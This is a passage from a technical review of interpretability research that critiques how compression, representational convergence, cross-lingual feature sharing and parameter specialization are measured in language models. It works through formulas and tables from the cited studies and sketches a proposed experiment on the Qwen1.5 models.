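The method ignores the length of the vectors, and 100 directions give only a coarse description of a space with thousands of dimensions. A small difference in direction could affect the model's behavior but barely change the estimate. Using 50 directions instead changed the values but not the pattern of expansion and compression. Conklin and colleagues say their measure is an estimate for comparing models on the same text, not the true entropy.

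Their bound is also approximate, because they assume that every extra bit about the input could provide a full bit about the output, and real text may not allow this. They could calculate the exact limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. Their claim that pretrained models are "optimally compressed" therefore goes further than their measurements.

Even a perfect measurement of compression wouldn't show that it causes generalization. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found both phases in small networks that classified handwritten digits. Two years later, Saxe, Bansal and others showed that compression can depend on which nonlinear function the network uses, and Goldfeld and colleagues argued that networks can generalize without compression. In the invented example, a model whose activations distinguish all eight prompts could still answer perfectly if its later layers didn't use the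 wording. Conklin and colleagues found compression in much larger networks, but they did not test whether a model generalizes worse when it is prevented from compressing.

### Other meanings of "more compressed"

Researchers also call activations compressed when they vary along fewer dimensions or when the activations for members of a category lie close together. These properties can change independently.

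| Measure | What the researcher compares | What counts as more compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Information ratio | Activations with inputs and outputs | Less information about the input for each bit about the output |
| Global dimension | Activations from many inputs or steps | Most of the variation lies along fewer straight directions |
| Intrinsic dimension | Each activation with its nearest neighbors | Activations vary in fewer ways within a small region |
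| Effective rank | The tokens of one prompt | The tokens differ along fewer directions |
| Category compression | Members of one category | The activations keep less detail about individual members |

A coiled wire shows the difference between global and intrinsic dimension. The coil takes up three dimensions, but an ant on the wire can only move forward or backward, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is 1. Straightening the wire reduces its global dimension from 3 to 1 and leaves its intrinsic dimension unchanged.

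*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports a similar split between these measures. It compares final-layer activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as they wrote out reasoning on problems in four domains. Global dimension is the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation. In law it fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, but in science it stayed almost the same (237 and 235), and in mathematics it was 501 in both. The intrinsic dimension was about 20 to 25 in every domain and both models. So the larger model's activations for legal reasoning were more compressed only when measured by global dimension.

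Anderson calls the change in law a phase transition, but a comparison of two models can't show whether it was sudden. The models also come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. The value 501 appears three times, so the method may have an upper limit near that number. These results are more useful as an example of how measures can disagree than as evidence of how scale affects legal or mathematical reasoning.

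Measures can also appear to conflict when they concern different sets of activations. In 2024, Emily Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises in the middle layers of language models. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found compression there instead. He tested 14 models from four families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and measured how much the tokens within a single prompt differ from one another. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $i$, the effective rank is

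$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 4 when the variation is spread evenly over four directions, and about 1.2 when 97% of the variation lies along one direction and 1% along each of the other three.

In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers, then rose in the later layers. The late activations reflected relations between the answer options, and the models' preference for an answer became strongest only after the minimum. Eliasof distinguishes this pattern from the information bottleneck because a low effective rank doesn't show which information the model has discarded.

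The two results about middle layers can both be true. For example, the tokens in each prompt could lie along a single line, with each prompt's line pointing in a different direction. Each prompt would then have an effective rank of 1, but activations from a thousand prompts could together fill a space with many dimensions. Eliasof found his pattern in every model, so it doesn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

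Category compression bears more directly on the difference between general and specific knowledge. Shani and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models group words into categories. The models formed broad categories similar to people's, but compressed them more and captured fewer of the fine distinctions within them. For example, people treat a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. A model that places all birds close together retains their shared category but loses some of the differences between them. Its weights may still contain many facts about penguins that it retrieves only when prompted. This difference between people and models also doesn't show that stronger models compress categories more than weaker ones.

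### The hypothesis that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the representations of neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks improve, even if they were trained on different data and with different objectives. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Much of the debate concerns vision and language models, because similarity between models that process such different inputs would be surprising.

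To compare two models, a researcher can give one a set of images and the other their captions, then check whether both models arrange the items similarly relative to one another. The researcher can't compare the activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions, and the same dimension may not represent the same thing in both.

Huh and colleagues mainly used neighbor overlap. For each of $n$ image-caption pairs, they found the $k$ nearest images in the vision model and the $k$ nearest captions in the language model, and counted how many pairs were in both groups:

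$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbors of pair $i$ in model $A$. If 3 of a picture's 10 nearest neighbors are also among its caption's 10 nearest neighbors, the pair scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that vision and language models shared more neighbors when the language model was more capable.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a more global measure. For each model, the researcher makes a table of the dot products between every two inputs, then centers the table by removing its averages. If the centered tables are $K_A$ and $K_B$, then

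$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator corrects for the size of the entries. This score also depends on distant inputs and on the exact values in the tables. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA. Their hypothesis therefore relied mostly on neighbor overlap from the start.

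### Correcting for width and depth

Even unrelated activations can have a similarity score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance can rise with model size.

One reason is width, the number of dimensions in the activations. The chance level of CKA grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider models score as more similar even when they are unrelated. Neighbor overlap hardly has this problem. If two models are unrelated, their groups of 10 neighbors among 1,024 pairs overlap by $10/1023$, or about 1%, on average, whatever the width.

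Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers to compare, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to reach a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the highest score, and did this many times. The threshold $\tau$ is a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If $s$ is the real score and 1 is the highest possible score, the calibrated score is

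$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of large models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The calibrated scores are about 0.125 and 0.118, so the large models appear more alike than the small ones before calibration but slightly less alike afterwards.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards, while neighbor overlap's correlation stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely in which inputs were near each other, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only in these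 local neighborhoods. The language models they tested were BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, all from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not continue in current models.

### The replies of September and October 2026

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the calibrated trend weakened with CKA.

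Another measure is global and ignores exact distances. It uses a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all the inputs with the shortest total length of links, like the shortest set of roads connecting every town. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across 204 pairs of the same kind, this score also generally rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap was 0.968.

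You and colleagues then required the models to agree about distances too. After rescaling the distances $D_A$ and $D_B$ for each shared neighbor or link, they gave it a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_A - \ln D_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

In this formula, $\tau$ sets how much disagreement the researchers tolerate and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$, 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$, and almost zero for $\tau = 0.01$.

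| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbor overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule has to lower the percentages. The more useful result is that their increase with model size also flattened, for both neighbors and trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

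Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question how much global structure the trees capture. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In the pairs of trees they compared, these links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the tree score mostly repeats a local measure. The trees also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

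They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. Calibration recalculates the highest score over all layers for each shuffle, so the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold. Activations in those layers vary along the most dimensions, but the two models may be most alike in other layers. If the chance level in the threshold-setting layers grows quickly with model size, the calibrated score can fall even while the models become more similar in other layers.

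In the first LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations separately, without comparing how the two models arranged the inputs. When they compared layers chosen in advance, either in the middle or at the end, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend. These results are a good reason to treat global convergence as unresolved, but they aren't evidence for it, because the chance levels that Gröger and colleagues identified are real.

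Neighbor overlap depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets if the number of neighbors stays the same. They concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a change in scale. Ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, but ten among a million are the nearest 0.001%. In their tests with sentence encoders and the last layers of vision models, overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the test set.

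The number of pictures affects what overlap between two models' nearest neighbors can show. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbors of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge may be pictures of other bridges, while among a million they may all show the Golden Gate Bridge. High overlap in the smaller set could mean that the models agree about the category, even if they disagree about the details that distinguish one photograph from another.

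### Why similarity does not show generality

Two models can have similar representations because they have learned the same specific facts. An exact copy of a model is perfectly similar to the original, even if everything they know is memorized. Separately trained models learn from much of the same public text, so they can share individual associations as well as general concepts.

Neighbor overlap counts general and specific similarities in the same way. Suppose two models place "Paris" close to "Madrid" and "Rome", which are also capitals, and two other models place it close to "Eiffel Tower" and "Louvre", which are in Paris. Both pairs of models get the same score. A researcher would have to examine which neighbors are shared to learn whether general concepts explain the similarity. Even neighbors from the same category are only weak evidence of a dedicated general concept, since Nava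 and Wyart found that word co-occurrence can produce much of the geometry of categories.

Word frequency could also explain why stronger models have more similar representations. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search, and found that their representations agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. Models could therefore agree more on a common individual, such as "Paris", than on a rare category, such as "scarab". Stronger models usually train on more text, which could reduce the noise for individuals and categories alike and make the models more similar without any shift toward general knowledge.

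Bangachev and colleagues also provide some evidence that models share representations of properties that apply to many things. They trained sparse autoencoders on different models, and the features often aligned better across models than the original activations did. This supports their proposal that different models represent each object as having the same attributes. But an autoencoder can also learn a feature that responds mainly to a single landmark, so better alignment doesn't show that the features are general.

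Low similarity is just as hard to interpret, because two networks can give identical answers with different activations. Suppose a network represents three cities at the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$. The first city's nearest neighbor is the second city. Another network doubles the first coordinate, which moves the second city to $(2,0)$, and its next matrix halves that coordinate to undo the doubling. Both networks produce the same output, but the first city's nearest neighbor is now the third city.

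Shi and colleagues proved that training can produce such differences. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that reconstructs its input from an intermediate representation. Under idealized training, two runs that start from different random weights end with a CKA below 1, and more data doesn't remove the difference. With a penalty on large weights, the difference disappears as the amount of data grows. They also studied two contrastive learners, which learn by distinguishing related pairs from unrelated ones. When the two were trained with different objectives, the order of all distances became the same in both, but the distances themselves still differed. In these simple models, similarity depends on the training method even when both networks have learned the same relations. Some of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions,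 so the proofs don't determine how similar two language models should be.

A more direct test of shared general knowledge would use invented entities. A researcher could give several models a prompt stating that an unfamiliar name is the capital of an invented country, then check whether the name's neighbors in the models' representations are more alike across the stronger models. None of the models could have memorized facts about that city. If every model represented it close to real capitals, and this held for different names and wordings, the similarity would have to come from the models' general knowledge of capitals and from how they process the prompt.

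## Testing whether stronger models reuse or specialize their parts

Two findings seem to conflict on whether stronger models reuse their parts more or specialize them more. Anthropic's researchers found that a larger Claude model used the same features for different languages more often than a smaller one did, which suggests more reuse. Hong and colleagues found that switching off the weights most active on one topic harmed performance on other topics less in stronger models, which suggests more specialization.

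### Features that several languages share

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were among the most influential features for all three. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used, although the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength.

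The languages shared concepts but not output words. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt, and swapping them changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese one.

To measure sharing more generally, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations. At each layer they recorded the set of features that were active anywhere in each version. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets for two versions, then

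$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the English version activates 1,000 features, the French version activates 900, and 600 features are active in both. Together the two versions activate 1,300 distinct features, so the overlap is 600/1,300, or about 0.46. Some features, such as those for punctuation, are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

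The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did.

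Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller one may have been worse at Chinese. If a model can't identify the topic of a Chinese paragraph about earthquakes, its earthquake feature can't be active for both that paragraph and its translation. Each model also needs its own feature dictionary, and a dictionary that represents the concept "large" with separate English and French features will show less sharing. Overlap between languages, like similarity between models, doesn't show how general the shared features are.

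### Whether sharing grows in open models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They counted neurons (single rows or columns of the weight matrices) instead of features. A neuron counted for a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on the sentences they tested in that language. It was shared if it counted for all six languages in the study, which ranged from English to Swahili. Their measure is

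$$\text{shared neuron ratio} = \frac{\text{number of shared neurons}}{\text{average number of exclusive neurons per language}}.$$

The ratio rose with each generation within groups of similarly sized models, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its correlation with multilingual test scores averaged 0.92 within groups. With only three data points, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the agreement between groups is stronger evidence than the average. Because model size is roughly constant within each group, the result reflects newer training rather than scale.

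The definition of "exclusive" also makes the ratio sensitive to a model's weakest language. A neuron is exclusive if it counts for a language but isn't shared by all six. A neuron that is used for every language except Swahili is therefore counted as exclusive five times, once for each of the other languages. If the next model generation learns better Swahili and starts using that neuron for it, the neuron becomes shared, even though nothing has changed in the other five languages.

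*Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of scale. It compared the features that best detected toxic text in different languages, and found that the overlap between languages was somewhat stronger and more stable in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. In both models, the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. This agrees with the Claude result, but toxicity is one narrow subject, and some pairs of languages overlapped much more than others.

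Other results suggest that models can come to share more features across languages without getting larger. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed BLOOM-1B through pretraining and found that sharing grew. Arabic and Hindi, which were rarer in the training text and use other scripts, shared less with the other languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even when no language dominated. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) studied a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and found features that 9 to 15 languages shared, mostly in the early and middle layers.

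The least favorable evidence comes from *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which found three patterns of feature sharing between languages across five open models. Sharing was low in some models and so high in Gemma that the paper's method could add little more. The most consistently shared features marked text structure, such as the punctuation that ends an answer or the verb that introduces one. A high overlap between languages could therefore consist mostly of features like these, with few that represent concepts such as "small".

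Some shared features carry grammatical content that affects the output. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-3-8B, and activating one feature for "plural" made a model predict plural verbs in several languages. There is therefore good evidence that shared features exist, but the claim that they increase with scale depends on a few comparisons between pairs of models.

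### The parameter specialization score

Hong and colleagues asked which value vectors in the MLP layers matter for one Wikipedia subject and not for others. For each of their 525 subjects, GPT-4o wrote ten multiple-choice questions from the subject's article. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on the ten questions and on 50 questions about five unrelated subjects.
2. Average the coefficient of each value vector over each set, and rank the vectors in each layer by the difference between the two averages.
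3. Set the coefficients of the top 10% to zero in every layer after the fifth, and ask all the questions again.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and average the five scores.

If $G$ is accuracy on general (unrelated) questions and $C$ is accuracy on questions about the chosen subject, the parameter specialization score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{|G_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}|}{G_{\text{before}}}.$$

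Suppose a model's accuracy on general questions is 0.70 before masking. After masking, its accuracy is 0.60 on general questions and 0.25 on questions about the subject. The score is $(0.60 - 0.25)/0.70 = 0.50$. If masking had reduced both accuracies to 0.25, the score would be 0, because the masked vectors would have mattered equally for both kinds of questions.

Across 20 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the score correlated strongly with accuracy on the same questions (Pearson 0.92, Spearman 0.93). Hong and colleagues conclude that stronger models store similar knowledge in more specialized vectors.

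### Whether the score only follows accuracy

A model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, so a weak model has little accuracy to lose. If masking lowers accuracy on a subject to 25% and leaves general accuracy $a$ unchanged, the score is $1 - 0.25/a$. That is 0.17 for a model with 30% accuracy, however specialized its vectors are, and 0.69 for a model with 80% accuracy. The score could therefore rise with accuracy even if specialization stayed the same.

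The results for different sizes of Qwen1.5 show that this can't be the whole explanation. The last column is calculated from the formula above.

| Model | Accuracy | Specialization score | Score if masking left only guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.61 | 0.019 | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.61 | 0.044 | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.075 | 0.66 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.121 | 0.67 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.184 | 0.70 |

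The last column rises by less than a fifth from the smallest model to the largest, while the measured score rises almost tenfold. The two smallest models have the same accuracy, but one scores more than twice as high as the other. Guessing may still lower the scores of the weakest of the 20 models, which would strengthen the overall correlation.

Hong and colleagues also had the models write out their answers, which GPT-4o graded. Guessing rarely succeeds in this format, so a weak model can no longer score 25% by chance. They report a similar trend, which is further evidence against guessing as the main cause. But the trend could also arise because stronger models withstand damage better, and this test doesn't rule that out.

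Two models with equally specialized vectors can get different scores. Suppose both have a general accuracy of 0.70, and masking reduces both to 0.25 on the chosen subject. One model has plenty of spare capacity and keeps 0.60 on general questions, while the other keeps only 0.35. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.14. To separate specialization from spare capacity, researchers would need to mask the same number of randomly chosen vectors in each model and compare how much accuracy falls.

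A high score also doesn't show that the vectors are specific to one subject. Each subject's set contains 10% of the vectors, so at most ten of the 525 subjects could have sets that don't overlap with one another. Because the comparison questions were about unrelated subjects, masking vectors used for all politicians would produce a high score for Barack Obama. Comparing him with other presidents would be a much better test. The researchers also used the same ten questions to choose the vectors and to measure the damage, so some vectors may matter only for the wording of those questions.

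*Capability Localization* reports that individual pieces of knowledge can't be localized in a model's parameters, but that what many pieces of data have in common may be localizable. If so, Hong and colleagues' vectors would be better described as serving topics than as storing facts.

In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy began to improve during pretraining while the score was still below 0.1, and the score rose more clearly later. In LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, the score was higher for subjects with more Wikipedia page views. This doesn't support the idea that models store rare entities in the most specialized weights. However, the models were also less accurate on rare subjects, which limits how high the score can be for them.

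### The continued-training experiments

Hong and colleagues offer another experiment as causal evidence. They trained LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B on web pages about ten popular subjects from the test. In each version, they trained a different set of value vectors.

| Vectors that training could change | LLaMA2 accuracy | LLaMA2 score | Qwen2 accuracy | Qwen2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.124 |
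| All | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.110 |
| Most active on the subjects | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.133 |
| All except the most active | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.114 |
| Random, same number as the most active | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.122 |

Training only the most active vectors gave the highest accuracy and specialization score in both models. The control with random vectors shows that training a few vectors isn't enough by itself.

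But the experiment changed where the model learned, not how specialized it was. The vectors already active on a subject may be the easiest place to add information about it, whether or not specialization helps the model use that information. When training could change all the vectors, accuracy rose in both models while specialization fell, so accuracy can improve without greater specialization. The differences are also small for ten subjects, and the ranges Hong and colleagues report around them overlap. LLaMA2's scores are puzzling too. Its 0.67 is more than three times the highest score in the comparison of model sizes, even though LLaMA2 is less accurate than most of the models in that comparison. A misplaced decimal point could explain this.

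### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can directly record which experts process which text. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) did this for OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It measured how much the experts used for different subject areas overlapped, using the same formula that Lindsey and colleagues applied to features. The overall overlap was about 0.87 in each model. A small "standing committee" of experts did much of the processing in every area.

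*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked inside the experts for neurons that only one subject area relied on. Most experts served several areas, but some held a disproportionately large share of one area's neurons. On new text, the share of that area's tokens sent to those experts was 3.65 to 26.01 percentage points higher than the share of other areas' tokens.

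These results are compatible because the overlap formula ignores how often each area uses an expert. If legal text and computer code use the same eight experts, their overlap is 1, even if one expert receives 25% of the code and 5% of the legal text.

Researchers also disagree about whether experts specialize in broad subjects, such as biology, or surface patterns, such as syntax, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). The paper's own examples are mostly narrow tasks. Experts in early layers tended to handle the forms of words, those in later layers syntax and then subject knowledge, and those in the last layers formatting. One expert in OLMoE handled patent and legal citations, a narrow task that still covers thousands of separate cases.

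Experts can also specialize by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how often two models used each expert for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts were used measurably more for one language, versus about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The threshold for counting a difference was low, so many of these experts were probably still used for both languages.

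The number of experts in a model also affects how specialized they are. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites earlier research in which models with few experts had several that covered the same unrelated concepts, while a model with very many had experts for chemical compounds or diseases. Researchers comparing a weaker and a stronger model would therefore have to keep the number of experts the same, or they could mistake the effect of a design choice for an effect of strength.

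### How both findings could be true

Reuse and specialization conflict only if they concern the same kind of variation, such as language or topic. Lindsey and colleagues varied the language while keeping the topic fixed, and Hong and colleagues varied the topic within one language. A part of the model can be shared across languages and still specialize in one topic.

| What the part responds to | Languages | Entities |
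|---|---|---|
| Cities in general | many | many |
| Barack Obama | many | one |
| French verb endings | one | many |
| A memorized French sentence about Obama | one | one |

Stronger models might have more parts like the one for Obama. They would reuse each part in every language, while the weights behind it would matter for fewer other people. Researchers have found such parts in one model, but no one has yet shown that models change in this way as they improve.

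Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond to one entity, which they call entity cells. They gave seven models varied prompts about each of 200 famous people and places, and standardized each neuron's activation against ordinary prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{average activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

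A neuron with an average response of 8 scores 32 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 8 if its standard deviation is 8, because its response then depends too much on the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall about Obama to 12.3% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. The neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed this kind of test. Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated a single entity's neuron at that position. The correct answer was among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

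The same neuron usually ranked first for misspellings of Obama's name, and Yona and colleagues found similar stability for "Paris" written in other languages. So a neuron can be specific to one entity and still respond to its name in several languages. However, multiplying an activation by −3 reverses and amplifies the neuron's contribution rather than just removing it, which could do damage even if the neuron normally matters little. The researchers also chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, and the evidence was weaker in the other six models. They didn't test whether such neurons become more common or more specific as models grow.

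### An experiment on one family of models

Qwen1.5 would be a good model family for testing the hypothesis, because Chen et al. and Hong et al. both studied its versions with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Researchers would choose facts that every version can state in English, French and Chinese, so that differences in knowledge couldn't explain the result. They would ask only open questions, since Elhelo et al. found that the parts a model uses for a fact can depend on the question format.

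For each entity, the experiment would use one set of English questions to find the most active value vectors, then mask those vectors and test the model on other questions. It would also mask the same number of random vectors and subtract the resulting damage, to correct for larger models being more resilient. The numbers below are invented to show the predicted pattern.

| Loss of accuracy after the correction | Smallest model | Largest model |
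|---|---|---|
| Same entity, new English questions | 40 points | 40 points |
| Same entity, French and Chinese questions | 10 points | 32 points |
| Related entity, English questions | 30 points | 8 points |

Between the smallest model and the largest, the share of the damage that carries over to other languages rises from 25% to 80%, while the share that carries over to a related entity, such as from France to Spain, falls from 75% to 20%. If the intermediate sizes follow the same trend, stronger Qwen1.5 models reuse their parts more across languages and specialize them more by entity.

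If damage to related entities didn't shrink as models got larger, the rise in Hong and colleagues' score would more likely reflect resilience, or specialization by topic. If damage to both related entities and other languages shrank, larger models would have narrower and more separate weights for each language, and the proposed reconciliation would be wrong for this model family.
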